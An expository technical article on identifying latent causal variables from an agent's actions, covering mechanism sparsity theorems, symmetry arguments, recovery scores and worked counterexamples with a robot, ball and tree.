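# Using an agent's own actions to identify latent causal variables

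## The problem of recovering hidden variables, and what actions add

Causal representation learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to recover the variables that produced raw observations, such as images, and the causal relations among those variables. For example, a camera above a table records hundreds of thousands of pixel values per frame, but the positions of three objects may be all that varies in the scene. Anyone who wants to move one object without moving the others needs those positions rather than the pixel values. The positions are latent variables because they help produce the image but no sensor records them.

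Latent variables cannot be identified from images alone, because many different sets of variables explain the same images equally well. Researchers have therefore looked for extra information that narrows the choice. When the images come from an agent, such as a robot or a program playing a game, recording the agent's actions takes little effort and provides such information. If a certain command moves only the robot, a log of the actions should help a learning algorithm tell which part of the image is the robot. How much the log helps depends on how the actions affect the latent variables. In some standard models, the variables can be identified no better from a full log of varied actions than from passive video.

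### A tree, a robot and a ball

*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2021) introduced a small example that contains all the parts of the problem. A camera films a tree, a wheeled robot and a ball, each with a horizontal position. A person or machine steers the robot by remote control, and a log records the torque on its wheels. The extended version, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2026), gives explicit equations for the scene.

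The latent state at time $t$ is the vector $z^t = (z_T^t, z_R^t, z_B^t)$ of the three positions. The camera turns it into an image $x^t = f(z^t)$ through the observation function $f$. This function is unknown and can be as nonlinear as a graphics engine, but it must be smooth and invertible, so that different positions always produce different images. If the ball could be completely hidden behind the tree, no method could recover its position from a single frame.

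The action $a^t$ is the torque. Each latent variable has a mechanism, a probability distribution $p(z_i^t \mid z^{t-1}, a^{t-1})$ that produces its next value from the previous state and the action. The tree's next position depends only on its last one. The robot's depends on its own last position, on the tree (it may run into it) and on the torque:

$$z_R^t = z_R^{t-1} + g_R(z^{t-1}) + a^{t-1} + \varepsilon_R^t,$$

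where $g_R$ collects the influence of the surroundings and $\varepsilon_R^t$ is Gaussian noise. The ball's position depends on its own past, on the robot that bumps it and on the tree it bounces off. Two tables of zeros and ones hold this wiring: $G^z$ for the effects of latent variables on one another from one step to the next, and the action-effect graph $G^a$ for the direct effects of actions. Here $G^a$ is the single column $(0, 1, 0)$, since torque acts directly on the robot alone.

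This set-up implicitly assumes that, given the past, the three variables take their next values independently, so no variable influences another within the same time step. Lachapelle and colleagues defend this assumption for fast cameras, because causal effects need time to travel. It fails for a slow camera, because if the robot hits the ball between two frames, both positions change together.

### Actions, targets and interventions

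An intervention is a change to the mechanism of one or more variables. A perfect intervention removes the influence of a variable's usual causes. For example, someone could pick up the robot and set it down at a spot chosen by rolling dice, which replaces $p(z_R^t \mid z^{t-1})$ with a distribution that does not depend on $z^{t-1}$. A soft intervention changes the mechanism but leaves the usual causes in place. Applying torque to the robot's wheels is a soft intervention, since its next position still depends on its previous position and on whether a tree is in the way.

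A recorded action, such as the log entry "torque 0.4", does not include its target, meaning the latent variables it affects. Suppose the remote control has ten unlabelled buttons. The log shows which button someone pressed and when, but the learning algorithm still has to work out which latent variables each button affects. Lachapelle and colleagues represent this case by giving each button its own index, with zero for "no button", and leaving $G^a$ unknown. Knowing the target requires more information, such as a manual that lists button 3 as driving the robot and nothing else. Even with the manual, we would not know which function of the pixels is the robot's position.

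An agent's action log doesn't always show when an intervention has occurred. If the agent's wheels spin on ice, the log records an action even though no mechanism has changed. The ball's mechanism can also change without a log entry, as when a cat knocks the ball. When an agent chooses an action because of what it has just seen, theorists disagree on when that action counts as an intervention.

### Grades of recovery

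A learning algorithm fits its own observation function $\hat f$, mechanisms $\hat p$ and graph $\hat G$. Two models are observationally equivalent if they assign the same probabilities to image sequences for every sequence of actions. Identifiability means that all observationally equivalent models have the same latent variables, up to a stated class of transformations. It assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, and it rules out failures that more data could not repair.

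The comparison between the true and the learned model runs through the entanglement map,

$$v = f^{-1} \circ \hat f.$$

The function $\hat f$ renders a point in the learned coordinates as an image, from which we can read off the true positions. Recovery is component-wise if each true position depends on only one learned coordinate and no two positions depend on the same one. The robot's recovered position may still be in inches, have left and right swapped, or appear as the third coordinate instead of the second. These ambiguities are unavoidable because pixels contain no units or numbering.

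At the other extreme, $v$ can be any smooth invertible map, and the learned coordinates may mix all the latent variables together. The model class determines which maps are possible. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) contrasts probabilistic principal component analysis, a linear Gaussian model where $v$ can only be a rotation, with general deep latent variable models, where $v$ can be any smooth invertible map.

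Partial recovery lies between the extremes, and the running example is a case of it. Lachapelle and colleagues show that, under conditions on how strongly and how sparsely actions affect the latent variables, the torque log isolates the robot's position in one learned coordinate. The other two coordinates may still mix tree, ball and robot in any proportion, because the torque log does not constrain the mixture. This may be enough for a controller that only steers the robot.

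### Why a good fit is not enough

Leave out the tree and the actions for a moment. Let the robot and the ball each drift towards a resting point, keeping 90% of their displacement at every step, with independent Gaussian noise of equal variance. Now define two new variables, a scaled sum and a scaled difference:

$$s = \frac{z_R + z_B}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad d = \frac{z_R - z_B}{\sqrt 2}.$$

This is a rotation by 45 degrees followed by a reflection, which doesn't affect the argument. Both $s$ and $d$ keep 90% of their value at each step. The noise in each has the same variance as before, and the covariance between the two noises is half the difference of the original variances, which is zero. Because the noises are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent. So $s$ and $d$ follow the same rules as the true positions, and a decoder that converts them back into positions before drawing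 the picture produces the same video. The two descriptions therefore cannot be distinguished with any amount of footage. The same problem arises when the noise variances are unequal, because the units of each variable are arbitrary, so the variables can be rescaled until the variances match and then rotated.

Current methods still face this difficulty. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns by predicting one representation from another instead of reconstructing pixels. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) studied a variant that pulls the representations of successive views together while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. They proved that, for Gaussian latent variables $z$ of the kind just described, every optimal representation equals $Qz$ for some rotation or reflection $Q$. This result is strong because it rules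 out all nonlinear scrambling, but it does not narrow down which rotation or reflection $Q$ is.

The leftover rotation does not matter for some purposes. Klindt and colleagues also proved that planning in the rotated coordinates yields the same plans at the same cost, provided the cost function does not change under rotation. A cost function that depends only on the ball does change. *DSReg* (2026), a paper on recovering individual latent variables without reconstructing images, gives typical examples of modules that use only a few variables at a time, such as a controller that moves one object or a monitor that watches one factor. A dense mixture of the variables can be useless to these modules even when it does not affect prediction.

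Adding a log of actions seems the obvious cure, and an example in Lachapelle and colleagues shows that it need not be. Their latent state follows $z^t = Wz^{t-1} + a^{t-1}e_1 + \varepsilon^t$, where $W$ is a symmetric matrix, $e_1$ is the vector $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ and the noise has the same variance in every direction. The action thus pushes the first variable only. With numbers chosen for illustration, imagine a rubber band between robot and ball, so that each pulls on the other:

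$$z_R^t = 0.6\,z_R^{t-1} + 0.3\,z_B^{t-1} + a^{t-1} + \varepsilon_R^t, \qquad z_B^t = 0.3\,z_R^{t-1} + 0.6\,z_B^{t-1} + \varepsilon_B^t.$$

Every symmetric matrix becomes diagonal in suitably rotated coordinates, and for this one the right coordinates are again $s$ and $d$. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$s^t = 0.9\,s^{t-1} + 0.71\,a^{t-1} + \varepsilon_s^t, \qquad d^t = 0.3\,d^{t-1} + 0.71\,a^{t-1} + \varepsilon_d^t.$$

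The second model predicts the same video as the true model for every sequence of actions, but its causal structure is different. In the true model, the robot and ball influence each other, and the action directly affects only the robot. In the rotated model, the two variables don't influence each other, and the action directly affects both. The true graph has five arrows, four among the latent variables and one from the action. The rotated graph has four, two among the latent variables and two from the action. A learning algorithm that preferred graphs with fewer arrows overall would therefore choose the wrong model, while one that counted only the arrows from the action would choose the right one.

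The symmetry of $W$ only makes the rotated graph tidy; the rotated model would fit equally well without it. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies general linear dynamics $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \xi_t$ with Gaussian noise and actions that vary in every direction even given the current state. Under a further condition on how predictable the state is, the best-fitting models recover the state up to a rotation or reflection $Q$, and every choice of $Q$ gives the same minimum loss. The varied actions determine how the state responds to each action, but only in the rotated coordinates, where the response is $QB$, and the training objective does not favor $B$ over $QB$.

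### The symmetry rule

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, found the general principle behind these examples. Start with a deterministic world in which the learning algorithm already knows the mechanism $m$, so that $z_{t+1} = m(z_t)$, and lacks only the observation function. Successive images then satisfy $x_{t+1} = f \circ m \circ f^{-1}(x_t)$. A rival $\hat f$ fits the data exactly when $\hat f \circ m \circ \hat f^{-1}$ is the same function of the image. Write $h = \hat f^{-1} \circ f$ for the map from true to learned coordinates, which is the inverse of the entanglement map. Rearranging gives

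$$h \circ m = m \circ h.$$

Applying the mechanism $m$ and then the transformation $h$ must give the same result as applying $h$ first and then $m$. Such an $h$ is a symmetry of the dynamics, which the authors call an equivariance. Conversely, each symmetry yields a rival model that fits the data perfectly, so the remaining ambiguity is exactly the set of transformations that leave the dynamics unchanged. If nothing ever moves, $m$ is the identity and every invertible map commutes with it, so the data do not constrain the choice of coordinates. If the mechanism is a physical law that has the same form in metres and inches, the data cannot determine the unit.

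When several known mechanisms operate at different times, $h$ has to commute with all of them, so only their shared symmetries survive. This is where actions come in. Suppose the mechanism is $m(z) = Mz + b$, with a fixed matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ that changes from step to step, as it would if $b$ were the push from an action. Take a candidate $h(z) = Qz + p$. Writing out the commuting condition for two offsets $b^1$ and $b^2$ and subtracting one equation from the other leaves

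$$Q(b^1 - b^2) = b^1 - b^2.$$

So $Q$ leaves the difference between the two pushes unchanged. With $d$ latent variables and $d+1$ offsets whose differences point in independent directions, $Q$ must be the identity. Ahuja and colleagues extend this to nonlinear $h$ under some regularity conditions and conclude that only a constant shift remains undetermined.

This result differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, in which varied pushes ruled out no rotation, because the learning algorithm is given more information. Here it is given the vectors $b$ in the true coordinates, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' setting it must estimate $B$ along with the rest. Ahuja and colleagues cover that setting as well. If the algorithm is given only a class of possible mechanisms, $h$ cannot be ruled out whenever it turns each true mechanism into some other member of the class, which they call an imitator.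 For the same system with $M$ and $b$ unknown, they find that the latent state is recoverable only up to an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a shift. The rubber-band example shows imitation, since changing coordinates to $s$ and $d$ turns mutual pulling into separate decay, which was also a permitted mechanism.

The rule also applies to random mechanisms, with equality of distributions replacing equality of values. In that setting, it explains why Gaussian noise makes recovery hard, since independent Gaussian noise with equal variances has the same distribution after any rotation. Ahuja and colleagues show that if each variable instead takes random steps from a known non-Gaussian distribution in the generalised Laplace family, the variables can be recovered up to order, sign and a shift, without any actions. Later work extends this framework. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) treats identifiability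 in general as the breaking of symmetries, and *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to transformations that are permissible for both the latent distribution and the observation process.

### How actions break a symmetry

We can shrink the set of surviving transformations by using more mechanisms or by allowing fewer alternative models. In the example of the robot and the ball with equal noise, suppose we add a lever that roughens the ground under the robot. Both noise variances are 1 when the lever is up, but the robot's rises to 4 when it is down. The noises in the coordinates $s$ and $d$ then have covariance $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$, so $s$ and $d$ are no longer independent given the past, and the rotated model falls outside the model class. Rescaling the variables doesn't fix this, because units that make the variances equal for one lever position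 make them unequal for the other. In this small linear system, no transformation that mixes the two variables survives both lever positions.

Torque shifts the robot's average position but doesn't change the noise, so it breaks the symmetry only with an added assumption about the action's targets. If the learning algorithm must use as few arrows from the action as possible, it rejects $s$ and $d$, because torque would need two arrows there instead of one. With three objects, the same requirement still allows a rotation that mixes the tree and the ball but leaves the robot's axis unchanged, which is why the recovery described above is only partial.

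Theorems in this field differ mainly in how they restrict the actions: few targets, effects that switch on and off, or effects that vary richly from one action to the next. Actions that change no mechanism don't help under any of these theorems, and *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) points out that mixtures may then stay indistinguishable. An agent must also try different actions in similar states so that their effects can be compared, and a trained policy may not do this.

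### Two scores for measuring recovery

Experiments need a number for how well a method has done. In simulations, where the true variables are available, the usual choice is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. One computes the correlation between every true variable and every learned coordinate, pairs them off one-to-one in the most favourable way, and averages the absolute correlations:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left|\,\mathrm{corr}\!\left(z_i, \hat z_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|,$$

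where $\pi$ ranges over all pairings. The companion score $R$ asks whether the information is present at all. One predicts each true variable by linear regression from all the learned coordinates together, and averages the correlations between predicted and actual values. A regression on all coordinates can do no worse than a regression on one, so MCC never exceeds $R$, as Lachapelle and colleagues note.

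A few cases simple enough to work out by hand show how to read the pair. Each case has two Gaussian variables with variance 1, which are independent in every row but the last.

| Learned coordinates | MCC | $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z_R$ and $z_B$ themselves | 1 | 1 |
| $s$ and $d$ | 0.71 | 1 |
| $z_R^3$ and $z_B^3$ | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| $z_R + \tfrac12 z_B$ and $z_B + \tfrac12 z_R$, true variables correlated at 0.8 | 0.98 | 1 |

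The second row shows the typical result of a rotation. Every correlation between a true and a learned variable has an absolute value of 0.71, but the two learned coordinates together determine both positions exactly. The gap between MCC and $R$ widens with more variables. A rotation that spreads each of sixteen variables evenly over sixteen coordinates gives an MCC of 0.25 and still an $R$ of 1.

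The last two rows show how MCC can mislead. Cubing each variable counts as perfect component-wise recovery, yet its MCC is barely higher than that of a complete mixture, because correlation measures only linear relations. $R$ also falls, which suggests that the cause is curvature rather than mixing. In the final row, each learned coordinate contains a substantial amount of the wrong variable, but MCC is still close to its maximum because the true variables are themselves correlated. A robot that spends its time pushing a ball around will produce data with this kind of correlation.

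## Theorems that use sparse effects of actions

The preference for models in which each action affects few variables is older than the theorems that justify it. Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, suggested that an agent could find the latent variables of its surroundings by working out what it can control. Later that year, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Factors*, developed the suggestion further. Their agent computes several features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ from each image and learns a separate policy $\pi_k$, a rule for choosing actions, to go with each one. Policy $\pi_k$ should change feature $\phi_k$ and leave the others alone. The score for this is the selectivity,

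$$\mathrm{sel}(x, a, k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x)|}{\sum_{j} |\phi_j(x') - \phi_j(x)|}\right],$$

where $x'$ is the image that follows $x$ after action $a$. Selectivity is 1 when only $\phi_k$ changes. Training raises the selectivity of every feature under its own policy, while an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it, keeps the features informative.

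This objective can rule out a rotation of the features. For example, suppose every action moves a square one step horizontally or vertically. If the features are the square's coordinates $x$ and $y$, each action changes exactly one of them, so a selectivity of 1 is possible. If the features are $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt2$, each action changes both by 0.71, so neither feature can score more than 0.5.

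Thomas and colleagues tested almost exactly this case, using a 2-by-2-pixel square on a 12-by-12 grid. Two of the agent's four features came to track the square's horizontal position, and the other two its vertical position. A plain autoencoder also reconstructed the images well, but its features did not separate the two positions. The method still worked when the environment ignored or randomised up to half of the actions. In another test, eight actions moved two handwritten digits, and selectivity alone, without reconstruction, recovered the coordinates of both digits, though more slowly. In a maze game, the researchers added a duplicate "up" command and a diagonal one. The agent assigned both "up" commands to the same feature, and the diagonal got no feature of its own because "down" and "left" already explained it.

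Nothing in these tiny worlds moves unless the agent moves it. The paper has no identifiability proof. Selectivity also counts all change between two images, whatever its cause. If the ball is rolling while the agent steers the robot, the robot's selectivity drops even though the torque did not affect the ball. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged that they could not account for ambient dynamics or other agents. The method also looks for policies that move one variable at a time. If every available action moves two objects, there may be no such policy in the true coordinates, and the objective may favor a mixture of variables.

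The theory of mechanism sparsity avoids both problems. It compares the effects of two actions taken from the same past, so motion that would happen under either action cancels out. It also counts arrows in the action-effect graph instead of requiring each action to affect only one variable. Lachapelle and colleagues describe it, "loosely speaking", as a formal justification for Thomas and colleagues' approach.

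Lachapelle and colleagues presented the first version of this theory at the Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning in April 2022. It covered a restricted class of mechanisms, such as Gaussians with fixed variance, and gave guarantees only for graphs that allow full recovery. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022) then addressed partial recovery in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*. In 2026, Lachapelle and colleagues published an extended version without either restriction in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The theorem numbers below follow that version.

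### The key equation

Suppose a learned model with coordinates $\hat z$ fits the data perfectly. The entanglement map $v$ gives the true variables as $z = v(\hat z)$. The theorems allow the next state to depend on the whole past, but to keep the formulas short, let it depend only on the last state and the last action $a$.

Since both models produce the same images, the learned mechanisms must be the true mechanisms written in other coordinates. The usual rule for changing variables in a probability density gives

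$$\hat p(\hat z^t \mid \hat z^{t-1}, a) = p\big(v(\hat z^t) \mid v(\hat z^{t-1}), a\big)\,\big|\det Dv(\hat z^t)\big|.$$

Here $Dv$ is the Jacobian of $v$, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial v_i / \partial \hat z_j$, the rate at which true variable $i$ changes with learned coordinate $j$. The determinant corrects for how $v$ stretches or squeezes space.

Now take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum, and differentiate with respect to the current state $\hat z^t$. By the chain rule,

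$$\nabla_{\hat z^t} \log \hat p = Dv(\hat z^t)^\top\, \nabla_{z^t} \log p + \eta(\hat z^t),$$

where $\eta$ is the gradient of the log-determinant. We know nothing about $\eta$, but it does not depend on the action. Differentiating once more, this time with respect to the action, therefore removes it:

$$\hat H = Dv(\hat z^t)^\top H, \qquad H_{i\ell} = \frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial z_i^t\, \partial a_\ell}.$$

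We can read $H$ as a table of effects, with one row per latent variable and one column per component of the action. If the mechanisms are Gaussian with fixed variance $\sigma^2$, then $H_{i\ell}$ is the rate at which $a_\ell$ shifts the mean of variable $i$, divided by $\sigma^2$. $\hat H$ is the same table for the learned model. So the learned effects equal the transposed Jacobian of the entanglement map times the true effects.

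The table $H$ is zero wherever $G^a$ has no arrow, and $\hat H$ is zero wherever $\hat G^a$ has none. Because the variables take their next values independently given the past, $\log p$ is a sum with one term for each variable. Differentiating with respect to $z_i^t$ leaves only the term for variable $i$, and differentiating that term with respect to $a_\ell$ gives zero unless $a_\ell$ enters the mechanism of variable $i$. This argument needs the assumption that no variable influences another within a time step. If the robot could push the ball within a single frame, the robot's position would also appear in the ball's term, and an action on the ball alone could produce a nonzero entry in the robot's row.

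To see what mixing does, write out one entry of the key equation:

$$\hat H_{j\ell} = \sum_i \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \hat z_j}\, H_{i\ell}.$$

If true variable $i$ depends on learned coordinate $j$, then an action that affects $i$ contributes to the learned effect on $j$. Mixing therefore tends to add arrows to the learned graph, so a model with few arrows usually has little mixing. But if these contributions cancel in the sum, a sparse learned graph could still have a great deal of mixing, so the theorems need an assumption that prevents systematic cancellation.

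### The two theorems

Theorem 1 of Lachapelle and colleagues covers continuous actions, such as a torque. It makes the following assumptions.

- *Observation.* Each image is $x^t = f(z^t) + n^t$, where $n^t$ is Gaussian noise of known variance, possibly zero. The function $f$ is smooth, with a smooth inverse on the set of images it produces, and that set is closed. The number of latent variables is known.
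- *No effects within a time step.* Given the past states and actions, the latent variables take their next values independently. Each of them can land anywhere on the real line.
- *Graph and smoothness.* The mechanisms follow the graphs $G^z$ and $G^a$, their densities have continuous second derivatives, and the possible actions fill out a region instead of being isolated values.
- *Perfect fit.* The learned and true models are observationally equivalent.
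- *Sufficient influence.* The effects of each action component on its targets vary enough, in a sense made precise below.
- *Sparsity.* The learned graph $\hat G^a$ has no more arrows than the true graph $G^a$.

The conclusion is that $\hat G^a$ equals $G^a$ up to the order of the latent variables, and that $v$ can mix variables only in ways that $G^a$ permits. The next subsection gives the rule for which mixing is permitted.

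The sufficient influence assumption applies to each action component $a_\ell$ with $m$ targets. For almost every value of the current state, there must be $m$ combinations of past states and actions for which the column $H_{\cdot\ell}$ points in $m$ linearly independent directions. Equivalently, no weighted sum of the effects on the targets can always be zero if the weights are fixed and not all zero. For an action with one target, this only means that the effect is not always zero. For an action with two targets, the ratio between the two effects has to change with the past states and actions.

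Theorem 2 covers discrete actions, such as button presses, where one can't differentiate with respect to the action. Its proof subtracts the gradient of $\log p$ under one action from the gradient under another, which cancels the term $\eta$ and gives the key equation with differences in place of derivatives. The other assumptions and the conclusion stay the same. The theorem applies to both perfect and soft interventions, with unknown targets.

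One of the authors' examples explains the words "almost any". A button changes one variable's distribution from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 to a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $1+\delta$. The difference between the two gradients is

$$\frac{\mu + \delta z}{1 + \delta}.$$

If the button changes the variance, this is zero only at $z = -\mu/\delta$. The theorem allows such exceptions, so a button that only makes a variable noisier, like the lever that roughens the ground under the robot, has sufficient influence on that variable.

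The proof of both theorems starts at a single point $\hat z$. Sufficient influence means that the effects of action $\ell$ can point in every direction within its set of targets. By the key equation, $Dv^\top$ must send all of these directions into the coordinates that have an arrow from $\ell$ in the learned graph. Because $Dv$ is invertible, we can renumber the learned coordinates so that its diagonal contains no zeros. The learned graph then contains every arrow of the true graph. If it also has no more arrows than the true graph, the two are identical, and any entry of $Dv$ that would create a further arrow must be zero. By continuity, the same numbering works at all points.

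This proof also shows how to satisfy the sparsity assumption without knowing how many arrows the true graph has. Given the other assumptions, no model that fits perfectly can have fewer arrows from the actions than the true graph. It is therefore enough to choose, among the models that fit perfectly, one with the fewest such arrows.

The perfect-fit assumption is more demanding for the data because it covers every sequence of actions, including those an agent would normally avoid. The conference version of the paper by Lachapelle and colleagues explicitly requires every action sequence to have positive probability, which rules out a policy that always brakes near the tree. A policy that gives every action some chance in every state would meet this requirement.

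### Which variables stay mixed

After we number the learned coordinates to match the true variables, the theorems leave the following rule. Write $G^a_{i,\cdot}$ for row $i$ of the action-effect graph, read as the set of action components that affect variable $i$. Then

$$G^a_{i,\cdot} \not\subseteq G^a_{j,\cdot} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v_i \text{ does not depend on } \hat z_j.$$

True variable $i$ may depend on learned coordinate $j$ only if every action that affects $i$ also affects $j$. The sum in the key equation implies that if $v_i$ depends on $\hat z_j$, then every action that affects $i$ needs an arrow to coordinate $j$ in the learned graph. When the true graph already has all those arrows, the dependence adds no arrows, so the sparsity assumption cannot exclude it.

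Suppose a remote control has two buttons. Button 1 affects only the robot, button 2 affects the robot and the ball, and neither affects the tree. Both buttons' effects have sufficient influence. The rule then gives the following results.

| True variable | Buttons that affect it | Learned coordinates it may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 1 and 2 | the robot's |
| Ball | 2 | the ball's and the robot's |
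| Tree | none | all three |

Only the robot is identified without mixing. A third button that affects only the ball would change this, because the ball would then respond to a button that doesn't affect the robot, and $v_B$ could no longer depend on the robot's coordinate. More generally, adding an action with sufficient influence can break a containment between two rows but never create one, so it can only improve the guarantee. Two variables that always respond to the same buttons stay mixed, however many buttons there are. A variable that no button affects may depend on every learned coordinate.

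Full recovery requires that no row of $G^a$ is contained in another. Lachapelle and colleagues state this as a graphical criterion. For actions alone, it says that for every variable $i$,

$$\bigcap_{\ell \in \mathrm{Pa}_i} \mathrm{Ch}_\ell = \{i\},$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}_i$ is the set of actions that affect variable $i$ and $\mathrm{Ch}_\ell$ is the set of targets of action $\ell$. In words, if we list the targets of every action that affects $i$, the only variable common to all the lists must be $i$ itself. When the criterion holds, $v$ acts on each coordinate separately and recovery is component-wise.

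The simplest graph that meets the criterion has one action for each variable. But an action can have many targets, and there can be fewer actions than variables. Sperner's theorem, a classical result in combinatorics, gives the largest number of subsets of $k$ items such that none contains another. It follows that four actions can separate up to six variables, and ten actions up to 252. With four actions and six variables, each action affects three variables, so the graph is not very sparse. But the theory only requires that any mixture of the variables would need more arrows than the true graph. Having more targets requires a stronger sufficient-influence assumption, since an action with three targets has to affect them in three independent ways.

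### Torque on the robot alone

In the example of the tree, the robot and the ball, torque shifts the robot's mean position by an amount proportional to $a$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The table of effects is a single column, $H = (0, 1/\sigma^2, 0)^\top$. This column never varies, but because torque has only one target, a nonzero effect is enough to satisfy the sufficient influence condition.

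The general proof is unnecessary here, because the key equation reduces to

$$\hat H_j = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\partial v_R}{\partial \hat z_j}.$$

The learned graph has an arrow from the torque to every learned coordinate on which the robot's position depends. If the graph is allowed only one arrow, the robot's position depends on only one learned coordinate. This coordinate is the same everywhere because the learned graph is fixed. The derivative of the robot's position with respect to this coordinate is never zero because $Dv$ is invertible, so the relation between the two is invertible. The argument does not depend on how the tree, the robot and the ball influence one another.

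For the tree and the ball, which no action affects directly, the row rule gives no protection. The possible dependence of the true variables (rows: tree, robot, ball) on the learned coordinates (columns) is

$$\begin{bmatrix} * & * & * \\ 0 & * & 0 \\ * & * & * \end{bmatrix},$$

where a star marks an entry that may differ from zero. The theorem gives an upper limit on the mixing, and other parts of the model may lower it. For example, if all three variables have independent Gaussian noise of equal variance and we consider only linear changes of coordinates, the robot cannot leak into the other two learned coordinates. Their noise would be correlated with the noise of the robot's coordinate, which the learned model does not allow.

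The ball stays mixed even though the agent can move it by driving the robot into it, because $G^a$ contains only the direct effects of actions. The push reaches the ball one step later, through the robot, and $G^z$ contains the robot's effect on the ball.

### Three actions, each on a different pair

Now suppose there are three latent variables and three actions. Action 1 affects $z_1$ and $z_2$, action 2 affects $z_1$ and $z_3$, and action 3 affects $z_2$ and $z_3$. No action affects only one variable, so the method of Thomas and colleagues would have no obvious policy to learn. But the rows of the graph are $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, and none contains another, so the graphical criterion holds. All three variables are recoverable if the actions have sufficient influence.

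Lachapelle and colleagues give a version in which they do. There are no dynamics, the noise is Gaussian with equal variances, and the means are

$$\mu(a) = \begin{bmatrix} a_1 + a_2 \\ a_1^2 + a_3 \\ a_2^2 + a_3^2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Action 1 shifts $z_1$ in proportion to its strength and $z_2$ in proportion to the square of its strength. Its column in the table of effects is $(1, 2a_1, 0)^\top/\sigma^2$, which points along $(1,0,0)$ at $a_1 = 0$ and along $(1,2,0)$ at $a_1 = 1$. These two vectors span the $(z_1, z_2)$ plane, and the same works for the other two actions. The agent has to use each action at different strengths, because a single strength would give only one ratio between the two effects.

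Buttons have no strength to vary, so the variation has to come from elsewhere. A button with two targets and no dynamics yields only one difference vector, and one vector cannot span two dimensions. Lachapelle and colleagues show two ways around this. If the learning algorithm knows that several different buttons share the same targets, even without knowing which variables these are, it can pool their effects. Alternatively, the dynamics can supply the variation. Let each variable drift by an amount $g_i(z^{t-1})$ that depends on the current state, and let each button cancel the drift of its two targets for one step. For button $\ell$ the difference vector is then

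$$-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, G^a_{\cdot,\ell} \odot g(z^{t-1}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so that only the drift of the targets remains. In one state the button may stop a fast drift in $z_1$ and almost none in $z_2$, and in another the reverse. If $g$ can point in all directions, sufficient influence holds. Here the dynamics help even if $G^z$ is dense, provided the agent presses each button in enough different states.

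### One push on two objects

Imagine that the robot and the ball stand on a conveyor belt and the action $a$ is the distance the belt moves. Both variables shift equally, and their Gaussian noises are independent with equal variance:

$$z_R^t = z_R^{t-1} + a + \varepsilon_R^t, \qquad z_B^t = z_B^{t-1} + a + \varepsilon_B^t.$$

In the rotated coordinates $s$ and $d$, the scaled sum and difference, this becomes

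$$s^t = s^{t-1} + \sqrt2\,a + \varepsilon_s^t, \qquad d^t = d^{t-1} + \varepsilon_d^t,$$

and the two new noises are again independent with equal variance. The true graph has two arrows from the action and the rotated graph has one. Both models fit the data perfectly, so a learning algorithm that looks for the sparsest graph will choose the wrong one. The cause is the cancellation described earlier: the effect on $d$ is the effect on the robot minus the effect on the ball, which is always zero. Sufficient influence fails because the two effects keep the same ratio in all circumstances.

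With sufficient influence, the robot and the ball would still be mixed with each other because they have the same row in $G^a$, but the row rule would keep the tree out of their two coordinates. Without sufficient influence, neither the difference $d$ nor the tree has an arrow from the action. If the tree's coordinate has the same kind of dynamics and noise as $d$, perhaps because the tree stands in a pot that people nudge about, the two can rotate into each other without any penalty. The true positions of the robot and the ball then depend on all three learned coordinates.

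This happens even if the shifts are unequal. If the belt carries the ball twice as far as the robot, a rotation by a different angle aligns one coordinate with the combined push. If the noises have different constant variances, we can rescale the variables before rotating them. This requires only that the push on the two variables is constant and the noise is Gaussian.

Constant pushes also undo the design with three pairs. Let each action shift its two targets equally, so that the columns of the effect table are proportional to $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$. We can rotate the axes so that the first axis lies along the first push and the first two axes together contain the second push. In those coordinates the pushes are

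$$(1.41,\, 0,\, 0), \qquad (0.71,\, 1.22,\, 0), \qquad (0.71,\, 0.41,\, 1.15).$$

Action 1 now affects one variable, action 2 affects two and action 3 affects all three, which gives six arrows, the same number as in the true graph. The rotated model satisfies the graph-size limit and fits the data perfectly, although its variables are mixtures of the true ones and its graph is wrong. The graphical criterion alone therefore does not guarantee identification, and evaluating a proposed experiment only by which actions affect which variables can be misleading.

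How often real systems have sufficient influence is an open question. In the conference version, Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that realistic mechanisms are complex enough to have it, because interactions in the world are complicated. This is plausible for collisions, friction and objects that block each other, but less so for the many devices built to be predictable. For example, a conveyor belt that carries everything at one speed, or a camera mount that shifts every object in view by the same amount, is close to the case where the condition fails.

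### What sparse links over time add

The same derivation works with the past state in place of the action. Differentiating with respect to the current state and then the previous one gives

$$\hat H^z = Dv(\hat z^t)^\top\, H^z\, Dv(\hat z^{t-1}),$$

where $H^z$ is zero wherever $G^z$ has no arrow. The Jacobian appears twice because the previous state is also in learned coordinates. In Theorem 3, Lachapelle and colleagues assume a learned graph $\hat G^z$ no denser than the true one and a version of sufficient influence for the latent variables. The row rule then applies to $G^z$ twice, once to its rows (what influences each variable) and once to its columns (what each variable influences).

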